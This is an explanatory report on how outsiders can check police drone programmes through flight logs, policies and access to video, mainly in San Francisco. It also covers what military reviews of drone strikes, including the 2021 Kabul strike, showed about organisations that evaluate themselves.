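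Outsiders can, however, use the log to check other official figures. The department reported about 1,122 drone deployments in its annual report for 2025, according to the San Francisco Public Defender's Office's *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026). That is close to Lipton and Hussain's figure for January to August, so the annual report probably left out the last four months. Subtracting the counts for 2024 and 2026 from AH Datalytics' total suggests roughly 3,000 flights in 2025. A deployment can involve more than one flight, but that probably doesn't explain all of the difference. In June 2026, the supervisors approved continued use of the drones "as described" in the annual report. If they relied on its figure, they may have thought the programme was much smaller than it was.

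### Six months of live video

For about six months, anyone with the right web address could watch live video from five San Francisco police drones. The link was improperly secured, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SFPD drone livestreams exposed operations online for months, investigation shows* (2026). WIRED first reported the exposure on 13 July 2026.

Two security researchers, Sam Curry and Maik Robert, found the link in mid-June. *Five Live SFPD Drone Feeds Were Publicly Available Online for Six Months* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that they watched the feeds for roughly two days and told Skydio, the drones' manufacturer, which quickly disabled the link. WIRED's Andy Greenberg told KQED that Skydio alerted the police.

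The feeds showed arrests, searches, vehicle stops and bystanders' faces. The Public Defender's Office says they also included thermal video, the drones' locations and information that identified the pilots. An ACLU analyst watched more than three hours of the recordings and concluded that the drones were a very powerful surveillance technology.

Outsiders learned more about what the cameras film on a call from the recordings than from two years of log entries. But the people filmed hadn't agreed to be used as examples. Someone officers detained and then released could have appeared live on the internet without ever finding out.

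The leak also revealed that the video feeds were open. An outsider couldn't have learned this even by reading every flight log entry for those six months, because the log doesn't record who has access to the video.

### The dispute over San Francisco's drone order

While the link was still open, the San Francisco Police Department was drafting a new general order on drones. The June draft allowed drones "in any situation in which a member may be deployed", except for banned uses such as harassment, personal business and monitoring people because of their race or religion.

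Proposition E requires community engagement before the Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the department, can consider a new policy, but it lets the chief waive that process. Chief Derrick Lew set out the requirement in his waiver letter of 30 June, SFPD's *DGO 10.12* (2026).

On 1 September, the Public Defender's Office and other critics urged the commission to reject the draft, mainly because of concerns about patrols. When police send a drone to a reported robbery, the report gives them a reason to fly, a place to look and a point at which to stop. On patrol, the pilot can watch people first and then look for a reason to investigate them. The critics listed five California departments that rule out patrols or general surveillance by drone. One of them is Chula Vista, which started the first DFR programme, so such a programme can work without patrols.

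SFPD says its DFR programme responds to emergency calls, and its *San Francisco PD Flight Dashboard* states that police are not using it "to proactively seek wrongdoing". But according to the Public Defender's Office, the 2025 annual report listed patrols as a use of drones. Both statements could be true if the patrols took place outside the DFR programme. The log has no code for patrols, so outsiders can't count them.

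The department also said it was "not interested" in using drones to monitor people at protests. The Public Defender's Office replied that this was a statement of intent, which a future chief could change. It also cited a San Francisco Chronicle report that police drones had flown over Pride for more than five hours in June 2024. The critics are right to want the limit in the policy. A written ban would also give outsiders a rule to check the flights against.

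There is also a dispute over who can approve new uses. AB 481 requires the supervisors to approve a new purpose by ordinance before police adopt it. The critics argue that the supervisors' June vote on the annual report doesn't count, because it was a resolution and came after the flights. They also say the vote didn't cover wording as broad as "any situation".

48 Hills reported that in September the commission postponed its decision and gave the department until the end of the month to answer the critics. On 14 October, the commission passed an amended order 5 to 1. According to Solinsky Duryea (2026), in *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*, the new version bans "general surveillance" and requires a warrant when police use a drone explicitly to look inside a home or an enclosed private yard. It still allows flights for "public safety". The order also needed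 the supervisors' approval, and on 12 November Bultman described the policy as still in development.

These are real concessions, but outsiders would struggle to check whether police honor them. A pilot could film a yard while looking for someone in the street, and the log would contain only an intersection and "Criminal Investigation".

AB 481 has led to similar disputes in other cities. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes heated hearings across the state as police seek to use drones in everyday patrols as well as emergencies. The hearings let residents ask questions before a programme expands, but residents need to know enough about the existing flights to ask the right ones.

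### When there is no policy to compare with

Even a detailed log is hard to judge without a written policy. In November 2026, the Genesee Signal published *Report card: How Rochester police and the Monroe County sheriff's drones measure up*, a review of two agencies in New York State. Both held waivers to fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), but neither had a written policy for those flights. The FAA's conditions still applied, but they cover only safety.

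The sheriff's office publishes a dashboard that is in some ways better than San Francisco's log. AH Datalytics' *Monroe County Sheriff's Office, NY* lists 247 flights from March to August 2026. About 93% have a case number, and all but two have a description of the call. There is also enough timing data to chart flights by hour, so a resident could check whether drones mostly fly at night. A resident couldn't check whether a BVLOS flight was within the rules, because there is no rule to check it against.

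The dashboard covers only Skydio aircraft. The Monroe County Sheriff's Office has full-time pilots and a separate Drone Response Team, according to its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Program*. If either uses another make of drone, those flights will be missing from the dashboard.

A records request can show that a rule is missing, which a dashboard can't. The drone policy in Vallejo, California, closely resembles others written by Lexipol, a company that supplies policies to police departments. It tells a drone coordinator to draft a protocol for authorising flights. When Open Vallejo looked into this, the department couldn't produce the records. Someone may have written a protocol that was later lost or that a poor search missed, but pilots are unlikely to be following one that the department can't find.

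New Orleans has the opposite problem. Its police keep a detailed log of each flight, but the council's August 2026 rule requires public reports only once a quarter. Quarterly totals can show whether drone use is shifting from shootings to noise complaints, but residents can't use them to examine a particular flight. A flight on the first day of a quarter also won't appear in a report for about three months. The city could publish much of the log each month without the names, and use the quarterly report to explain trends.

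### Who can see the video?

People could use video to answer many of the questions that a log leaves open. In 2021, Arturo Castañares, the publisher of *La Prensa San Diego*, asked Chula Vista for a month of its police drone footage. The city refused to release any of it, arguing that all the footage came from police investigations and was therefore exempt from disclosure under California's public records law. A trial court agreed.

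In *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023), an appeals court rejected this blanket exemption. Police may withhold footage that belongs to an investigation file. They may also withhold footage from a flight made to find out whether someone was breaking the law, even if they never opened a file. But the exemption doesn't cover footage from a flight that only gathers facts about a situation, such as a mountain lion in a neighbourhood or a stranded motorist.

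In 2024, the California Supreme Court declined to review the appeal ruling, so the case returned to the trial court, which had to apply these distinctions to the footage. The ruling gives reporters only limited help, because police can still withhold most footage of suspected crimes, including footage from flights in which software or a pilot picked out the wrong person.

Under the *Castañares* ruling, whether police can keep drone video secret depends on why they flew the drone. AH Datalytics' copy of San Francisco's log includes a well-being check and a search for a missing adult, both coded as criminal investigations. That code alone shouldn't keep the videos secret, but a reporter who sees only "Criminal Investigation" may not bother to ask for them.

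Police can choose to release footage, and San Francisco's department posts some on social media to show that its drones work. These videos feature successful arrests, so the public can learn little from them about how often flights go wrong. A random sample would be more informative, even if an independent reviewer watched it privately and published only the results.

Privacy is a good reason not to post everything. Footage of a mountain lion may show a family in their garden, and footage of a well-being check may show someone in a mental health crisis. Chula Vista argued that hiding such details would take too much work. The appeals court left the trial court to weigh that burden again for any footage outside the exemption. People in a video usually have a stronger claim to see it than the general public, and a department could let them view it without publishing it.

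The public, the press and the courts may have to ask for drone video quickly. In San Francisco, the pilot marks which videos have value as evidence, and the department may delete the rest within 30 days. The flight log for July 2025 is dated 11 August, more than 30 days after the flights in the first 11 days of July, so a resident who learned of one of those flights from the log might have found that the video was gone.

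Criminal defendants have a better chance of seeing footage, because their lawyers can demand relevant evidence from prosecutors and challenge the flight in court. A judge might then learn where the pilot pointed the camera and decide whether police needed a warrant. But most people filmed by drones never face charges, so the flights that courts review are not a representative sample.

### What should a public flight log contain?

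On 9 May 2026, a San Francisco drone flew for seven minutes to a shooting near Church and 19th Streets. The entry for the flight gives a case number and the code "Criminal Investigation". It doesn't show whether a caller or a sensor reported the shooting, who launched the drone, or whether the drone followed anyone.

The table below gives a fuller entry for an invented flight to a gunshot alert.

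| Field | Example entry | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Flight number | 4018 | Whether any flights are missing from the sequence |
| Incident number | Same number as the dispatch record | What police knew when the drone took off |
| Trigger | Sensor alert; vendor's analyst judged it gunfire | How often sensor alerts lead to flights |
| Permission | Policy clause on shots fired; BVLOS waiver | Whether the policy and waiver cover the flight |
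| Times | Alert 21:14:05; launch 21:14:13; arrival 21:15:20; landing 21:27:40 | Whether anyone had time to consider the launch |
| Launch decision | Automatic; pilot 12 on duty | Whether a person approved the flight |
| Pilot's workload | Two other drones in the air | Whether the pilot could watch this one closely |
| Route and camera | Path by block; camera on at arrival; thermal camera on for 40 seconds; no warrant | Whether police filmed along the way or may have needed a warrant |
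| Software | Followed one person for six minutes; pilot confirmed the target after 50 seconds | How long the drone followed someone whom no person had chosen |
| Outcome | No casings or victim; officers stopped and released the person followed | How often such flights find a shooting or lead to a mistaken stop |
| Video | No value as evidence; deletion in 30 days; no other agency has a copy | Whether there is still time to request it |
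| Review | Reviewer outside the drone unit found no breach | Whether anyone independent checked the flight |

If the department's policy requires a pilot to approve every launch, a launch eight seconds after the alert should raise questions about that approval. According to the entry, the drone also followed someone for 50 seconds before the pilot confirmed the target. An outsider could reasonably ask what the pilot was doing with the other two drones during that time.

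Patterns across many entries would be even more useful. Suppose officers find casings, a victim or other evidence of gunfire after 20 of 100 alert flights. Some of the other 80 alerts may also have been for real gunfire, because a shooter can miss or pick up the casings. But a council that approved the flights to help gunshot victims would have good reason to look more closely at those 80.

The pilot shouldn't have to type most of this. The drone, the dock and the dispatch system can supply the times and the route automatically, which also makes those details harder to change. People would still have to enter the reason and the outcome, so those fields most need independent checks.

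A log this detailed creates its own privacy risks. An exact route could lead a violent former partner to the person who called the police, and an entry published too soon could warn a suspect that officers are watching. Rounding the route to the block and delaying sensitive entries would reduce these risks. Identifying pilots by number would keep their names private while still letting outsiders notice a pattern in one pilot's flights. If the department has to withhold an entry, it could publish the flight number with a general reason, such as "juvenile" or "live investigation". Outsiders, like auditors, also need to see which flights the department refused, cancelled or cut short.

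## What did military strike reviews show about an organisation evaluating itself?

A public log can show that someone reviewed a drone flight, but outsiders can rarely check whether the reviewer was right. After some air strikes, however, reporters and human rights investigators have visited the places that drones filmed, talked to survivors and compared what they learned with the military's own conclusions. Some of those conclusions were badly wrong, often because people had misinterpreted aerial video.

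### From watching to striking

Most US air strikes against Islamic State (ISIS) went through strike cells, remote operations rooms where aircrew, intelligence analysts, lawyers and weapons specialists worked together. *Finalist*, the Pulitzer Prizes' reprint of Azmat Khan's December 2021 New York Times investigation, describes the steps before a strike. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation study required by Congress, describes what happens afterwards.

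| Step | Who does it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Drone crews and analysts | What people at the site are doing |
| Identification | The officer who can approve the strike, with analysts' advice | Whether there is "reasonable certainty" that the target serves the enemy |
| Civilian-harm estimate | Analysts and weapons specialists | How many civilians the strike would probably kill or injure |
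| Legal review | Military lawyers | Whether the strike would be lawful |
| Approval | The same officer who judged the identification | Whether the military gain justifies the expected harm |
| Last check | Pilot | Whether to abort, for example because a civilian has walked into view |
| Assessment | A civilian casualty cell, using records from the unit that struck | Whether the strike "more likely than not" harmed civilians |
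| Investigation | Investigators, if a commander orders it | Why it happened |

For a planned strike, analysts might study video recorded over several weeks and run a computer estimate of casualties. But most strikes against ISIS were "dynamic", meaning a cell found a target and attacked it within minutes or hours. In urgent cases, a quick look at the video could replace the formal estimate.

Khan found that the command that had approved a strike often also examined it. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a legal study, lists relying on units to investigate themselves among the problems with military investigations. McNerney and colleagues add that junior staff with no formal training for the job often ran the civilian casualty cells.

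### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the US evacuation of Kabul, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, attacked the airport, killing 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that US leaders at the airport and in the strike cell then received more than 60 reports about further attacks over 36 hours, some of them contradictory (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

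On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that intelligence had linked to ISIS-K. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52, and the strike cell followed it for eight hours. The military killed the driver without knowing his name. He was Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer who had worked since 2006 for Nutrition and Education International, a Californian aid group.

The New York Times later reconstructed his day from security camera footage and interviews with more than a dozen co-workers and relatives. Its report appeared in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*. The table compares that report with Central Command's timeline.

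| Time | What the strike cell saw | What reporters learned |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Men collected a bag at the suspected compound | Ahmadi's boss had asked him to pick up a laptop, which may have been in the bag |
| 9:35 | The car reached another compound and three men went in | This was the aid group's office |
| 12:11 | The car stopped at an office building | Ahmadi had driven colleagues to a police station to ask if they could give food to refugees |
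| 2:00 to 3:47 | Men loaded the boot with what the cell took to be explosives | Ahmadi and a guard had filled containers with water for his family |
| 4:51 | The car backed into a yard about 3 km from the airport, where a suspected accomplice approached it | Ahmadi had come home, and his cousin went to greet him |
| 4:53 | A missile hit the car and a large fireball followed | There was no sign of a second, more powerful explosion |

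The strike cell's commander had the authority to fire. The drone operator had quickly scanned the yard and seen only one man, so the cell believed that no civilians were near the car. Relatives said several children had run out to meet Ahmadi and climbed into the car as he parked. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children, the youngest two years old.

McKenzie said this was "not a rushed strike", because the cell had watched the car for eight hours. He also said the cell had been under "extreme time pressure" and couldn't study the target's normal pattern of life. Both may be true, but the eight hours were less reassuring than they sounded, because the cell still didn't know who was driving.

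### How the official account changed

At a Pentagon briefing the next day, which CNN (2021) broadcast, a general said the strike had hit an "imminent ISIS-K threat" and cited "significant secondary explosions" from the car. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called it a "righteous strike" and reasoned that the secondary explosions showed the car had contained explosives.

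Central Command's own analysts reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike, but officials initially said there were "no indications" of any, according to Common Dreams. Central Command publicly acknowledged possible civilian casualties about six hours after the strike. The public learned about the analysts' reports only in January 2023, after the New York Times sued for the records. The newspaper received 66 pages with redactions, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

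A Times reporter had visited the house the morning after the strike and returned four days later. Experts who examined the photographs and videos saw no collapsed walls and only one dent in the gate, which suggested a single blast. The Times published its findings on 10 September. A week later, 19 days after the strike, McKenzie admitted it had been a "tragic mistake". Central Command now thought gas from a propane tank had most likely caused the fireball. A second look at the drone footage had shown a few partly hidden figures moving in the yard.

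McKenzie said his investigators had used some of the newspaper's material. The Washington Post and CNN had also conducted their own investigations (Gnych and Purkiss, 2021). Central Command had started its investigation before any of these reports appeared, so it might have reached the same conclusion without them. But its leaders had publicly defended the strike during the investigation, which must have made it harder for anyone inside to tell them they were wrong.

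### What the inspector general found

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then ordered a second review, led by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general. Said's team was outside the strike planners' chain of command but still inside the Defense Department. The team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021).

In November, Said reported that nobody had broken the law. He blamed "execution errors" combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. Once the cell suspected the car, it read an ordinary working day as preparation for an attack. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the review also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch.

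Dawn's *US watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike that killed 10* quotes Said calling the cell's conclusion "not unreasonable" given what it knew. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* adds his explanation that he had weeks to study data that the cell had to digest in hours. That is a good reason not to punish an analyst for missing a blurred figure, but it is a weaker defence of the organisation, because the organisation decided how many people would look for civilians and how confident they had to be before anyone fired.

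Critics objected mainly to the lack of consequences. The review recommended no disciplinary action, and in December Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that nobody would be held accountable. Its Washington director, Sarah Holewinski, asked Congress to find out why earlier reviews had not led to concrete change. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Responding to Kabul Strike Investigation, CIVIC Calls for Overdue Changes* called for new targeting policies. The Pentagon also classified the full report, so outsiders couldn't check whether the evidence supported Said's summary.

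According to Coffee or Die, Central Command's review had already reached largely the same conclusions as Said's, so Said's independence seems to have added less than the reporters' visits did. The crucial fact was that the containers held water. Investigators could learn this from the guard who helped fill them, whereas another officer watching the same video, however independent, could only have guessed it.

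### Would an appointed dissenter have helped?

Said's main proposal was to put a "red team" in the strike cell, meaning someone whose job is to argue against the identification. In Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, he describes this person telling the others that what they were seeing "could also be very benign".

A calculation with invented numbers shows why that could matter. If the cell starts with a 10% suspicion that a car carries a bomb, then sees six actions and treats each as twice as likely from a bomber as from anyone else, its suspicion should rise to about 88%. But if an ordinary driver is just as likely to do each of these things, the suspicion should stay at 10%. Commuters also collect bags, drop off passengers and load containers. A dissenter could have asked at each stop what an innocent driver would have done differently.

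The dissenter could also have suggested ways to find out, such as having the cell check who occupied the building where the car spent much of the day. An aid group's office would have been an important clue. A check like this is more useful than a general reminder to be careful, because the result could change the decision.

An appointed critic may not be enough. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who genuinely disagreed with a group stimulated better thinking than people playing devil's advocate. Colleagues may also stop listening to someone whose job is to object every time. The role would probably work better if it rotated and the critic could demand a delay or another camera angle.

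A dissenter could also stop a justified strike. ISIS-K was trying to attack the airport, and rockets flew from near the first compound the next morning. If the car had carried a bomb, a successful objection could have led to many deaths. Said's review identified a plausible remedy but did not test it. To judge it fairly, the military would have to replay past cases, including genuine threats, and count how many mistaken strikes and how many justified ones a dissenter would have stopped.

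### What hundreds of other assessments showed

The Kabul strike was unusual because so many reporters were able to investigate it. Khan's work covered far more cases. The New York Times used records requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018.

The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, or about 16%. It may have been right to reject others, because some described places where it had no record of a strike. Its methods are more worrying. Officials had interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. They regularly dismissed reports because the video showed no bodies, even when the footage was too short to be conclusive. They recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases, and none of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing.

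The Times visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others that the military had dismissed or not yet assessed. On these visits and others in Afghanistan, it found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted. Captain Bill Urban, the military's spokesman, replied that honest mistakes were not in themselves grounds for discipline. That is fair, but an organisation can fail to count deaths even when no one has committed a crime.

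Video was a poor basis for these verdicts because a camera can't see, for example, a body under a collapsed roof. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010 in which, in 19 of 21 cases, aerial video missed civilian casualties that investigators later found on the ground. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%, but even 70% is very high.

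McNerney and colleagues found that assessors often required positive proof of civilian deaths, particularly after strikes on buildings, even though the military's own standard was to accept a report that was more likely true than not. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that a report is true, then watches a video that shows no bodies. If such videos show no bodies in 90% of the cases where civilians died, the chance should fall only to about 57%, and the assessor should still accept the report.

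In March 2017, for example, US forces bombed a school in the Raqqa area of Syria because they believed that 30 ISIS fighters were using it. The military first rejected reports of civilian deaths because it had no photographs or video to confirm them. It changed its verdict after Human Rights Watch and a United Nations commission interviewed local people, including victims' relatives, and found that civilians had been living there. In several other cases, the military reversed its verdict after finding more of its own footage.

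Outside evidence can overturn an internal verdict, but it is unclear how often it would if every verdict were checked. McNerney and colleagues don't give a rate for such reversals, and the Times did not choose its sites at random. The military did rely on reports from outside sources, which accounted for 58% of the civilian casualties it identified from 2015 to 2017.

An organisation can detect most incidents and still miss most of the victims. In the campaign against ISIS, military sources helped to identify 168 of 191 credible incidents, or 88%. This seems to contradict the finding above, but McNerney and colleagues explain that the military was good at noticing small incidents, with victims in vehicles or in the open, and much worse at noticing strikes on buildings, which tended to kill more people.

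Official and outside estimates of civilian casualties could differ greatly. For the battle of Raqqa in 2017, the US-led coalition accepted responsibility for 240 civilian casualties, while Amnesty International, Airwars and local groups estimated between 774 and 1,600. The outside groups didn't have the military's strike records, so their figures could also be wrong, but three months of fieldwork gave them evidence that the coalition lacked.

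### Why didn't the reviews lead to better ones?

Part of the problem was poor record-keeping. Some staff typed strike logs by hand, and some members of a civilian casualty cell couldn't open the classified network that held the official damage assessments. One official had to fly to another country to get a copy of a video database. After an intense series of strikes in Iraq, a team of ten had to reconstruct three days of events to learn whether a coalition bomb had hit a particular building. In Army Times' *Pentagon's civilian casualty tracking a hot mess* (2022), McNerney says even the defence secretary's office had trouble getting data.

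Investigators also treated each strike as a separate event. The people involved in a strike often didn't see the results of the investigation, so they couldn't learn from it. Lawrence Lewis, a co-author of the RAND study, looked for patterns across many assessments for an official review in 2018. He told the Times that almost all of his findings were cut from the report.

In its companion study of Raqqa, RAND credits the military with following its own rules. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) quotes RAND's statement that nothing in the study accuses coalition forces of violating the law of war. RAND still found that the rules did too little to prevent avoidable harm. Reviewers who only ask whether a crew followed procedure may never discover that the procedure is inadequate.

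In January 2022, Austin ordered a plan to fix these problems. According to InterAction's *Civil Society Guidance for the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022), he wanted a centre of expertise on civilian harm, standard ways to collect and learn from data, and better responses to victims, including payments and public acknowledgement. The finished plan had more than a hundred actions, spread over fiscal years 2022 to 2025. The Center for Civilians in Conflict and the Stimson Center (2024) set up a system to track the department's progress and warned that the plan would need sustained attention and money.

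Congress wrote the new centre into law at the end of 2022, but in March 2025 news organisations reported that the Defense Department, under Secretary Pete Hegseth, planned to close it and the office responsible for civilian-harm policy. A law can require a centre to exist without giving it enough staff to do its work. New York's inspector general for the police has had a similar problem.

### Human judgement and Directive 3000.09

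The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" for every case or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before troops use them.

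The Kabul strike would have satisfied almost any requirement for human judgement. People followed the car, interpreted what it did, chose the moment and fired, but they shared a mistaken belief. Requiring human judgement is therefore not enough, because the quality of that judgement depends on what those people know and whether anyone can challenge them.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, such as drones that only carry a camera, and it applies to the military rather than the police. These limits make sense for a policy about weapons, but excluding unarmed drones leaves a gap even in war. A commander can rely on a mistaken identification from an unarmed drone, and the directive would apply only to the weapon that then hits the target.

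### A route planner and a targeting system

Software makes it harder to judge an identification. Lugo and Davis illustrate this in a June 2026 study of military purchasing rules, *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, which compares two hypothetical systems. One plans fuel-efficient aircraft routes from known data about weather, airspace and aircraft performance. The other combines pictures, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a person.

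A route reviewer can check whether the software applied known rules to the right inputs. Entering the same data again should produce the same route. The targeting system instead gives a probability, which may be wrong even if the system works as its makers intended. Its supervisor has to recognise when conditions differ from those it was tested in, and must be able to overrule it or switch it off.

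Lugo and Davis then asked whether the Pentagon's purchasing rules would help an office plan for these demands. They considered five areas and found explicit guidance in only one, testing. For human oversight, they found many principles but no required plan and no standard point at which someone must check that a person can override the system in practice. An office could therefore follow the rules and buy a targeting system without working out how anyone would supervise it.

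This was an exercise on paper, and one analyst made all the ratings, so it doesn't show how well real offices or operators perform. The distinction is still useful for police drones, which often contain both kinds of software. A department with good procedures for checking routes may wrongly assume that those procedures also cover the software that picks out people.

The study also suggests that police flight logs should record which software version each drone was running. Lugo and Davis found no clear requirement to link each release of a system to the data, model and settings that produced it. Without that link, investigators may not be able to tell why a system failed. If a police drone follows the wrong person in June and the manufacturer updates the software in July, a reviewer needs to know which version was running in June to find other flights with the same fault.

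### Which lessons apply to police drones?

Police reviewers can get evidence from the ground much more easily than the military could in Syria. They can ask the officers who went to the scene and phone the person those officers stopped. A ten-minute call may reveal that the person was running for a bus, which video would not show.

However, outsiders are less likely to discover a mistake by the police than one by the military. After a deadly strike, relatives know that someone has died and can tell reporters. People whom a drone follows for six minutes may never know it was there, and so never complain. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence of good surveillance than a lack of bodies on video was of a strike that killed no civilians. Police departments need to look for mistakes themselves, through random samples and planted tests.

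The military's error rates don't apply to police drones. Most of the worst misses involved people inside buildings, whereas police drones mainly film people outdoors and from much lower. The legal standards also differ, because the law of war allows an attack expected to kill some civilians if the military gain is great enough, and police departments have no comparable licence to accept harm to bystanders.

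Most police mistakes are also easier to put right, since officers can release someone they have wrongly stopped. Appointing a dissenter for every ten-minute flight would be excessive, but the idea suits slower decisions that could end in violence, such as using hours of drone video to plan an armed raid. The police could ask someone who hasn't followed the case to explain the same video as if the suspect were innocent, and to say what they could check before they go in.

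Police departments could also count how often later evidence reversed their verdicts, a figure that would have been valuable in the military studies. They would need to keep the original verdicts to do this. If a department reported no reversals in a thousand reviews, an auditor should ask how many of those reviews included evidence from anyone other than the police.
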